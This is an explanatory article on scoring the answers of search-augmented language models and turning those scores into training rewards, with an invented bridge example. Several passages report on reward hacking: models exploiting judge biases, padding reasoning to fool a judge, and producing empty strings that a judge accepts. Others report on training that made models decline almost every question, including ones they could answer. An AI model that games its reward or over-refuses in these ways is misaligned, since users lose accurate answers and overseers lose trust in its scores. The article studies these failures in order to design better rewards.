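# How to score the answers of search-augmented language models: accuracy, citations, faithfulness and completeness as reward signals

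## What is being scored, and how a score becomes a reward

A search-augmented language model uses a search engine to answer questions. It writes search queries, reads the pages they return and writes an answer that cites them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such products. Search lets the model answer questions about events after its training data end, and the citations let readers check the answer.

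Anyone choosing between two search-augmented language models, or training a better one, has to turn the quality of an answer into a number. This is fairly simple for a short factual question with one agreed answer, because a program can compare the model's answer with the right one. But *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations between the public and search-augmented models, and classed only 19.3 per cent of the prompts as factual lookups. Most of the others asked for things like a recommendation, an analysis or a synthesis of several sources. These prompts have no single right answer, and a response can be good in one respect and poor in another.

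### From the question to the cited answer

The older design, retrieval-augmented generation, typically searches once and writes once. In the newer design, agentic search, the model decides when to search, how to phrase the query, and how to work the results into its reasoning (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*).

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of the loop in *Search-R1*. The model first writes some reasoning. When it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. At the closing marker, the surrounding software halts the model, runs the query and pastes the results into the text between a second pair of markers. The model continues from there and may search again. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence saying that the model made a mistake and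 will rethink. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its action limit.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, gave their models browser-like tools. A search tool returns the title, address and a snippet of each result, an open tool shows the first part of a page (10,000 characters in their experiments), and a find tool returns the text around a keyword on the opened page. In scoring, a page can therefore count as retrieved even if the model saw only a snippet of it.

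The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, write it as

$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T, y),$$

where $a_t$ is the model's $t$-th search, $o_t$ is the text that the search returned, and $y$ is the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also list the reasoning that the model writes before each action. A trajectory therefore mixes text that the model wrote (reasoning, queries, answer) with text that came from outside (snippets and pages), and training has to keep the two apart.

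Readers mostly judge by $y$, and some scores use only $y$, but others also need the rest of the record because the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, using one or two of the clues in a question and ignoring the other conditions, or by making something up that happens to be right.

### An invented example: the Calder Bridge

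The bridge, the pages and the answer below are invented, so that later sections can apply every score to the same text. A user asks when the Calder Bridge closed, why it closed, what the repair cost and when it reopened. The model retrieves five pages, A to E, and writes:

> The Calder Bridge closed in March 2021 [A][D] because a girder had cracked [A][B]. It reopened in June 2023 [B]. The repair cost £12 million [C]. It was the county's longest closure.

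| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge closed in March 2021 | A, D | Both pages support the claim | True |
| 2. A girder had cracked | A, B | Page A supports the claim; page B does not | True |
| 3. The bridge reopened in June 2023 | B | Nothing about the reopening | True; the date is on page E, which the answer does not cite |
| 4. The repair cost £12 million | C | The same figure, £12 million | False; the repair cost £8 million |
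| 5. It was the county's longest closure | None | – | None of the five pages supports it |

The answer also leaves something out. A weight limit is still in force on the bridge, and a good answer would have mentioned it.

### Claims, judges and the four dimensions

The table is organized by claim. A claim is one checkable statement, and most of the scores in this field count claims. One sentence can contain several. The first sentence of the Calder Bridge answer contains two, each with its own citations. Miroyan and colleagues split answers into pairs of a claim and a cited page, and had a language model label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

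Four dimensions recur in the literature, and the example fails somewhere on each of them.

- Accuracy is whether what the answer states is true, or matches a reference answer, whatever it cites.
- Citation quality has two halves: citation recall is the share of claims that the sources attached to them fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.
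- Faithfulness concerns where the claims came from: a claim is grounded if anything the model retrieved supports it, cited or not, and a citation is faithful if the model relied on that source when it made the claim and did not find a plausible source afterwards (post-rationalisation).
- Completeness is the share of the needed content that the answer contains.

Truth and citation quality diverge more often than one might expect. Claim 3 is true but badly cited, while claim 4 is wrong by £4 million even though its citation fully supports it. Scoring only citations would rank claim 4 above claim 3, and scoring only truth would reverse that order.

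Answers can be marked by a fixed rule or by a language model. Jin and colleagues used a rule that gives the final answer 1 if it matches the reference string exactly and 0 if it does not. Huang and colleagues used F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference. Such rules are cheap to run and predictable, but they need a short answer and a known reference, and most of what people ask has neither. For those questions, researchers use a language model as the marker, called an LLM judge. The judge receives the question and the answer, often with a reference, a list of criteria or the text of a cited page, and returns a mark. Miroyan and colleagues ran their citation check, which used an LLM judge, on only about 800 of their 24,069 conversations because pages were hard to scrape and the model calls were expensive.

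### The same number as a score and as a reward

A score can be used to compare finished systems or to train one. A score used for training is called a reward, and the model learns to increase it. If the reward depends only on how well the final answer agrees with a reference, it is an outcome reward.

The difference matters because every score has flaws. Suppose a judge gives slightly too much credit to long answers. In a comparison of finished systems, this raises the scores of wordier systems but doesn't change the systems themselves, and an analyst who knows about the flaw can correct for length. In training, the model changes in response to the score, and longer answers are one way to raise it. After enough steps, the model may write very long answers only because the judge rewards length.

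This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied this idea to language models trained against a learned reward, using a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then fell as training moved the language model further from its starting point. The 2026 paper defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true one.

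Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the mark that a judge gives as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Random noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias always pushes the score the same way, so its effect can accumulate during training. Normally nobody can observe the terms separately. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a known bias themselves. They trained a small model against a judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular set of words. They tested four such features on two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight settings the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or stalled.

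The damage could be large. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. None of these tasks involved search, a planted bonus is cruder than most real biases, and the "clean" score was itself only a judge's mark. Still, the experiment separates the two quantities about as well as anyone can.

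Making a judge more accurate does not necessarily stop models from exploiting its errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges that marked a model's ordinary answers to maths problems almost without error. Models trained against some of them still came to produce empty strings that the judge accepted as correct, and of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited more often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore reveals little about how it will score the odd answers that may emerge in training. Exploitation was better predicted by how often the model produced a given odd string, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. However, Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models to produce such strings occasionally, and models without that fine-tuning exploited nothing.

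Search systems have their own flaws that a model can exploit. Zhang and colleagues reward answers for statements that the cited pages support, so a model could raise its reward by citing a great many pages. To prevent this, they read at most 20 cited URLs per answer.

### How training uses the reward: GRPO

Most of the training experiments discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods used a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO compares attempts with one another, without a second model.

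For each question the model makes several attempts. Each is a rollout, that is, a trajectory sampled during training. A rule or a judge gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of five rollouts (the group size that Huang and colleagues use) answers correctly and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the success and 0.04 for each failure, for a total of 0.80. Dividing by four (one less than the number of rollouts) gives 0.2, whose square root, 0.447, is the sample standard deviation. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.447 = 1.79, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.447 = −0.45.

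*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) divides by five instead of four, so the same rewards give 2.0 and −0.5. The ranking does not change, but the sizes of the values cannot be compared across papers.

Training then makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far the probabilities can usefully move in one update. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the example, the reasoning, queries and answer of the successful rollout all get 1.79, even if some of the queries found nothing useful. If a failed rollout contains a search that found the right page, the tokens of that search still get −0.45. Jin and colleagues mask out the text of the retrieved pages so that it doesn't contribute to the update, because the model did not write it and training on it can have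 unintended effects.

Two properties of the formula matter when designing a score. The first is that it gives rare successes a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards and Zhai and Wang's version of the standard deviation, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. One correct rollout among five gets 2.0, while four correct rollouts among five get 0.5 each. This is sensible when the success is real, but when the judge has accepted a bad answer to a hard question, the mistake gets the same large advantage. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems.

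Second, the formula discards the scale of the rewards. If a judge scores five answers 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the advantages are again 1.79 for the first answer and −0.45 for each of the others. A difference of 0.1, which may reflect only the judge's taste in phrasing, affects the model as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

When all five rollouts score 0, or all five score 1, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the outcome reward gives no signal. Such ties are common. Zhai and Wang trained a model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with eight rollouts per task, and found that in about 40 per cent of groups all eight rollouts scored the same. *DAPO* (2025) proposes sampling extra questions and discarding those that the model always or never gets right. This keeps the training batch full of useful groups, but it also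 discards whatever the failed attempts contained. Huang and colleagues describe two trajectories that both score zero, although one retrieved part of the evidence and the other retrieved none. Training can use that difference only if retrieved evidence also earns credit, either as a bonus added to the reward of the whole trajectory or as credit for the particular search that found it.

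## Scoring accuracy: is the answer right?

Suppose a user asks only what the Calder Bridge repair cost, and the reference answer is "£8 million". There are three common ways to score the model's reply against that reference.

Exact match gives an answer full credit if it is identical to the reference answer and no credit otherwise. Before comparing the two, the program converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and articles.

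Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. *ZeroSearch* (2025), a method for teaching models to search without a real search engine, uses an equivalent form as its reward:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reply} + \text{words in the reference}}.$$

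"About £8 million" has three words, the reference has two, and they share two, so F1 is 4/5 = 0.8.

The third way is to ask an LLM judge whether the reply means the same thing as the reference.

| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Same meaning as the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 million | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| About £8 million | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| £8m | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| £12 million | 0 | 0.5 | No |

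Token F1 gives the false figure half marks because it shares the word "million" with the reference answer, and gives the correct "£8m" zero. Exact match rejects two correct replies but accepts no wrong ones, which is typical of it. *CLEV* (2025) found that exact match severely underestimates models' performance, but that human markers tend to agree with the matches it does find.

Exact match can greatly underestimate accuracy. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark the answers of 12 systems to 301 factual questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to reply in long statements, scored 12.6 per cent by exact match and 71.4 per cent by human marking. Some correct answers were marked wrong because the reference list didn't include them, such as "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing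 where the list had "Peking".

The errors also changed the ranking. The best system by exact match scored 53.2 per cent, against 33.9 for a version of InstructGPT that had seen some example answers. Human markers put the InstructGPT version ahead, by 75.8 to 73.1, so adding the same correction to every system's score would not have fixed the ranking.

LLM judges can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently, but they sometimes accept fluent wrong answers. Of 86 InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong, 47 contained material that no source supported. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 when used as a judge, and GPT-4 accepted nine. Judges have improved since then. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, the majority verdict of several judges agreed with human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers. However, a model in training can still learn to exploit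 a judge's mistakes. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025), an LLM judge checked whether a search agent's reasoning mentioned the right names. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge gave it credit for names that were not there.

### The Search-R1 reward

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on exact match and nothing else:

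$$r = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}),$$

where $a_{\text{pred}}$ is the text that the model puts between its answer markers and $a_{\text{gold}}$ is the reference. They gave no reward for correct formatting, because the model already kept to the format. They also avoided a learned reward model, which would have cost more to run and might have had quirks for the language model to exploit.

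The simple reward worked well. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained on two question sets and tested on seven, had an average exact-match score of 0.431. The same model family scored 0.304 with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and 0.276 when trained with the same kind of reward but no search engine.

Search-R1 is easy for others to build on because training needs only questions with short answers, not hand-written example searches, and the code and trained models are public. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call it a representative baseline, and they copied its data, retriever and search loop so they could vary one component at a time.

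Many later systems replaced exact match with token F1. *ZeroSearch* did so because its "exact match" reward had led to very long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct answer. Strict exact match would have scored these long answers 0, so the reward probably only required the reference answer to appear anywhere in the reply.

Whether F1 is a better reward than exact match is unsettled. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on exact match gave an average exact-match score of 0.422, and training on F1 gave 0.391. The F1-trained model also scored lower on F1. It had increasingly stopped answering, though its accuracy when it did answer had not fallen much. A missing answer and a wrong one both earned 0, so the reward gave the model no incentive to answer. Deducting 0.1 if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered fixed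 this and raised the F1-trained model's score to 0.429.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, got the opposite result with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it three times with each reward, using a different random seed each time. After at most 180 training steps, the average score was 0.271 with the exact match reward and 0.305 with the F1 reward, and exact match came last with all three seeds. With longer training, it came last with only two of the three.

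They suggest that a small model matches the reference exactly so rarely that most GRPO groups contain only zeros and give the model nothing to learn from, whereas F1 still scores a near miss above a hopeless answer. They did not record how often groups tied, so this remains a hypothesis. It would help explain the conflict with Xu and colleagues, who used a larger model and an older training method, PPO, which does not score attempts against a group.

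Jayadas and colleagues also tried F1 with a minimum score of 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, so part of the reward was for formatting. In the longest runs, this version had the highest training reward of the three but the lowest rate of exact matches during training.

### When should a model decline to answer?

The Search-R1 reward gives 0 for admitting ignorance, the same as for a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Three-way marking scores "I don't know" separately, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for declining.

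If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p$ on average and declining earns $r$ for certain. The model should answer when $p > r$. With $r = 0.5$, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer also costs a penalty $c$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$, and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}.$$

A scheme that gives nothing for declining and deducts a full point for each error ($r = 0$, $c = 1$) therefore has the same 50 per cent threshold as one that gives half a point for declining and deducts nothing for errors.

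Training doesn't always follow this arithmetic. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had no prior training in search, with $r$ set at 0.05. In theory, the model should have declined to answer only when its chance of being right was below 5 per cent, but it declined 99.9 per cent of the time and got nothing right.

GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason. When every attempt in a group is wrong except one that declines, the refusal gets the same large advantage as a single correct answer would, whether $r$ is 0.05 or 1. A model that starts out weak fails most questions, so many of its groups are like this. Once it always declines, it has no correct answers to learn from.

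Their own method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), sets a different $r$ for each question. They first run an ordinary trained model, one that never declines, on every training question and record its success rate $p$, counting anything below 5 per cent as 5 per cent. The starting value for declining is then

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Declining earns a lot on questions that the model usually fails and little on those it usually gets right. Take a question that it answers correctly one time in four. With $\gamma = 1$, declining earns 0.75 and clearly beats answering. With $\gamma = 0.2$ it earns 0.24, so the two are about equal. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.2 therefore moves the break-even point from a 50 per cent chance of success to about 25 per cent.

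A second mechanism adjusts $r$ based on the whole training batch. If the model declines to answer more often than the success rates predict, $r$ falls, below zero if necessary. If it declines less often, $r$ rises.

For the main experiment, Zhang, Fan and colleagues taught the model to search by having it imitate 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model. They then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 questions, using an LLM judge to mark the answers and adding a reward for good citations. They tested it on three sets of questions that require several linked facts. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and RA-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

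| Reward for declining | Accuracy | Declined | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 0.012 | 0.559 | 0.556 |
| Fixed, $r = 0.2$ | 0.488 | 0.239 | 0.649 | 0.553 |
| Fixed, $r = 0.4$ | 0.469 | 0.338 | 0.708 | 0.561 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.509 | 0.225 | 0.664 | 0.573 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.529 | 0.192 | 0.662 | 0.585 |

Per thousand questions, AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones than the model with no reward for declining, a tradeoff most users would accept. Its advantage over a fixed reward for declining is smaller. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the AWA-RL model declined about as often as the model with a fixed reward of 0.2 and was about two points more accurate.

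The choice of $\gamma = 0.2$ as best also depends on the metric. RA-F1 is $2N_c/(2N - N_r)$, where $N$ is the number of questions, $N_c$ the number answered correctly and $N_r$ the number declined. Declining therefore raises the score only when the chance of being right is below half the current RA-F1, here about 28 per cent. This is close to the break-even point that $\gamma = 0.2$ sets in the reward. Someone using the system for medical questions might want a much higher threshold, and so a different $\gamma$.

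Three-way marking also makes the judge's wrong rejections more harmful, because they can teach a model to decline questions it can answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer from memory or decline, with $r = 0.5$. One judge had no reference answers and accepted only replies it was almost certain were correct. On twelve of the 750 training questions, the model correctly named the capital of a former state, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98 per cent of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known, including the capital of the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 per cent of the refused questions correctly. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Training with a judge that could see the reference answers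 did not cause it, which is a good reason to supply them wherever they exist.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

Long answers seldom have a reference answer to compare against, so researchers check each claim separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. A language model splits a biography into short factual statements, a checker compares each with Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each statement to make sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, then runs several searches for each remaining statement and decides whether the results support it.

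The share of supported claims measures precision, and a model can raise it by saying less. Three of the five claims in the Calder Bridge answer would pass (the closing date, the cause and the reopening date), so the answer scores 0.6. Deleting the wrong cost and the unsupported "longest closure" raises the score to 1 and improves the answer. But an answer that says only "The Calder Bridge closed in March 2021" also scores 1.

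Wei and colleagues therefore added a recall term. They choose a number $K$ of supported facts that a reader might want, count recall as the number of supported facts divided by $K$ (capped at 1), and take the harmonic mean with precision. With $K = 5$:

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
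| Without the cost and "longest closure" | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Closing date only | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

This ranks the three versions sensibly. But recall here counts any relevant fact, whether or not the user needed it, so a model could raise its recall by adding the bridge's length and the river's name.

Both problems matter more in training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that models trained directly on an automatic factuality score learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. The paper's reward therefore combines factual precision with separate terms for detail and relevance.

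Marking is easier when the question specifies what the answer should contain. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists and uses an LLM judge to mark each item. The judge agreed with human markers on 92.8 per cent of 3,313 items.

The Calder Bridge user asked for four things, and the answer gets only the repair cost wrong. It scores 0.75 if each item earns equal credit, and 0 if every item must be right, the same as an answer with four errors. The strict rule suits a user who will act on the whole answer, but in training it creates the ties that leave GRPO with no signal.

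Item-by-item marking has a different weakness, which is that a model loses nothing by inventing an item it could not find. The answer would earn 0.75 whether it gave the wrong cost or left the cost out. Applying three-way marking to each item fixes this. With $r = 0.5$, an answer that admitted it could not find the cost would earn 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

All of these scores reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. A model that has narrowed the reopening date to two possible years and picks one at random will be right half the time.

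A model can also answer correctly from memory. In Jin and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the reference on 40.8 per cent of questions without search. Training without a search engine raised that to 53.9 per cent, and Search-R1 reached 63.8 per cent. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model searches well. The gap between scores with and without search is proportionally much wider on MuSiQue, where each question needs several linked facts. The scores there were 8.3 per cent without search and 19.6 per cent with it.

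*MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, rewards a correct answer more if the model gave it from memory than if it searched, to discourage needless searching. Fewer searches save money, but a remembered fact may be out of date, and the model has no retrieved page to cite for it.

A model can also ignore part of the question. Suppose the user wants the name of a bridge that closed in March 2021, reopened in June 2023 and still has a weight limit. One model finds a bridge that closed in March 2021, checks nothing else and answers "Calder Bridge". Another confirms all three conditions before giving the same answer. Exact match, token F1 and an LLM judge that compares the answer with the reference would all give both models full marks, although the first could have been wrong if a second bridge had closed that month.

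## Scoring citations: precision and recall

Scoring citations requires only the answer and the pages it cites, whereas scoring accuracy requires a reference answer or a new search to establish the facts. Citation scoring therefore also works on questions with no agreed answer, but it only shows whether the cited pages contain what the answer states.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources, the standard behind most of these scores. A statement meets it if an ordinary reader would accept "According to this source, [statement]". The source doesn't have to be right. "According to page C, the repair of the Calder Bridge cost £12 million" passes because page C gives that figure, even though the repair actually cost £8 million.

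### The two formulas

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned the standard into a pair of scores for an audit of four commercial products. Citation recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their cited sources together fully support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}},$$

and citation precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N},$$

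where $N$ is the number of citations in the answer, $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their claim, and $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support part of a claim which needs several sources. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

In the Calder Bridge answer, the cited pages support three of the five claims (1, 2 and 4), so recall is 3/5. Four of the six citations support their claims (A and D for the closing date, A for the girder, C for the cost), so precision is 4/6. F1 is 0.63.

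Using both scores makes each one harder to game. A model could raise recall by attaching every page it found to every claim, but this would lower precision. It could also get perfect precision by citing a source for one easily supported claim and no sources for the rest, which would lower recall.

Neither score measures whether a source is accurate, so claim 4 gets full marks on both. If the model had given the correct figure, £8 million, but still cited page C, recall would have dropped to 2/5, precision to 3/6 and F1 to 0.44.

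Liu and colleagues relied on human annotators. In the same year, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions, and the systems answer them from collections of 100-word passages. An entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another, reads all the passages cited for a sentence. It returns 1 if the sentence follows from them and 0 if it does not. Recall is the average over the $n$ sentences:

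$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(C_i, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a sentence, $C_i$ is the set of passages it cites, and $\phi$ is the model's verdict. A sentence with no citation scores 0. Measured against human annotators, the automatic verdicts were right 85.1 per cent of the time for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision.

Answers with similar accuracy can differ widely in citation quality. In one ALCE experiment, ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from memory, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3 per cent of the correct short answers and had a citation recall of 26.7 per cent. When ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages instead, the figures were 40.4 and 73.6 per cent.

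### Splitting the answer and pairing claims with citations

Automatic citation scoring generally takes five steps: split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its citations, fetch the sources, judge whether they support the claim, and combine the verdicts. Each step involves a choice that can change the score.

Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both treated each sentence as one claim. The Calder Bridge answer then has four claims instead of five. Page A supports both the date and the cause in the first sentence, and page C supports the sentence about the cost, so recall is 2/4. Precision drops more than recall. Page D no longer counts because it supports only the closing date, and page A already supports the full sentence. Only two of the five citations count (page A is now counted once in the first sentence), so precision is 0.40 and F1 is 0.44, down from 0.63.

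*ALiiCE* (2024) shows the same problem in a real answer. One citation supported a whole sentence, so the sentence-level score marked a second citation as redundant, although it was a reasonable source for one of the sentence's two claims. *ALiiCE* therefore breaks sentences into smaller claims before scoring the citations. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes both this change and a shift from entailment models to general language models as judges.

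Judges need more context for smaller claims. They can't check "It reopened in June 2023" without knowing what "it" is, so Liu and colleagues had annotators read each statement together with the question and the rest of the answer. A citation after two statements can also be ambiguous, because it might belong to both or only to the second.

The scorer must also decide which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt questions to the user and the system's statements about itself. If the Calder Bridge answer ended with "I hope this helps", exempting that sentence would keep recall at 3/5, while counting it as an uncited claim would lower recall to 3/6.

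Sometimes a system drops a citation while writing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation errors in systems where several models work together. In one example, a research model wrote a note citing a 1992 Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter, and the model that assembled the report paraphrased the note without the citation. The uncited claim lowers recall, even though the system had a source for it.

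### Fetching the sources

A scorer can check a claim against a short passage or the whole page. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily. With a short passage, though, a good citation fails if the supporting sentence is elsewhere on the page. A whole page gives a citation more chances to pass, including on text that the model never read. Long sources can also cause errors. *ALiiCE* warns that joining several passages may exceed an entailment model's input limit, which cuts off part of the evidence.

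*DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial products by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, left out about 15 per cent of the addresses because paywalls or missing pages made them unreadable. Leaving out such sources can inflate an answer's precision. If page B returned an error, excluding it would remove both bad citations from the Calder Bridge answer and raise precision from 4/6 to 4/4.

An invented address also returns an error, so the same rule can remove invented citations, the worst kind, from the count. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from real ones that do not support the claim. According to the paper, existing benchmarks for research agents do not check whether cited addresses exist.

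Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) describe their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. When a system supplies only the title of a source, the benchmark can award half credit if the LLM judge finds that the title fits the claim.

### Judging support, including claims that need two sources

Many citations support only part of a claim. In another example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a report stated that PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5 per cent of its annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the model had been given but did not cite. A yes-or-no judge should fail this claim, but a judge with a middle grade can give it partial credit.

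Partial support is harder to score when a claim needs two sources. For example, an answer might contain the sentence "The bridge closed in March 2021 and reopened in June 2023", scored as a single claim. Page D gives the first date and page E gives the second. Together they fully support the claim, so it counts towards recall. Whether D and E count towards precision depends on the scoring rule.

Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation if the claim's sources together support it fully and no single source does. Gao and colleagues use a removal test instead, because their entailment model does not detect partial support. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and the remaining citations still do. If the citations together do not support the sentence, they all score 0.

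Hwang and colleagues count any citation that supports at least part of its claim. The simplest method counts a page only if it supports the whole claim by itself. The table applies all four rules to the sentence about the two dates, with an imaginary page F that gives both.

| Pages cited | Partial support counts if no page is enough alone | Removal test | Any partial support counts | Each page judged alone |
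|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| A, D, E | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| D, E, F | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The second row shows a flaw in the removal test. Pages A and D both give the closing date, so the claim is still supported when either one is removed, and the test marks both as irrelevant although the claim needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes some citations of this kind. When they compared it with human judgements, about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable.

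Judging each page alone is inexpensive and easy to automate, but it gives no credit for combining sources, which is much of what people want from a research report. Splitting the sentence into two claims solves the problem here, but it would not help with a claim such as "the bridge was closed for 27 months", which can't be split and depends on both the closing and reopening dates.

### Combining the verdicts

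A scorer can average precision over citations, claims or answers. Pooling all the citations in the Calder Bridge answer gives a precision of 4/6, or 0.67. Hwang and colleagues calculate precision for each claim and average the results. The four cited claims score 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, which gives 0.625. The gap is small here, but it grows when citations are unevenly spread across claims. If the model added eight more good citations to the claim about the closing date, pooled precision would rise to 12/14, or 0.86, while the average by claim would stay at 0.625.

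Citation precision across several reports also depends on whether you average the reports' scores or pool their citations. Suppose one report has two citations, both good, and another has 98, of which 49 are good. Averaging the two scores gives 0.75, because each report counts equally. Pooling the citations gives 0.51, because each citation counts equally and 98 of the 100 come from the second report.

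### FACT: the citation check in DeepResearch Bench

Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests these agents on 100 tasks written by experts, half in English and half in Chinese. It checks their citations with a method called FACT.

1. An LLM judge extracts each cited statement from the report and pairs it with the address it cites.
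2. Where several statements cite the same address for exactly the same fact, the judge keeps one.
3. A web tool fetches the text of each page.
4. The judge decides whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement, yes or no.

If report $t$ has $N_{u,t}$ distinct pairs, of which $N_{s,t}$ pass, its citation accuracy is $N_{s,t}/N_{u,t}$, or 0 if it cites nothing. The system's score is its average citation accuracy over all reports. Effective citations is the average number of passing pairs per report.

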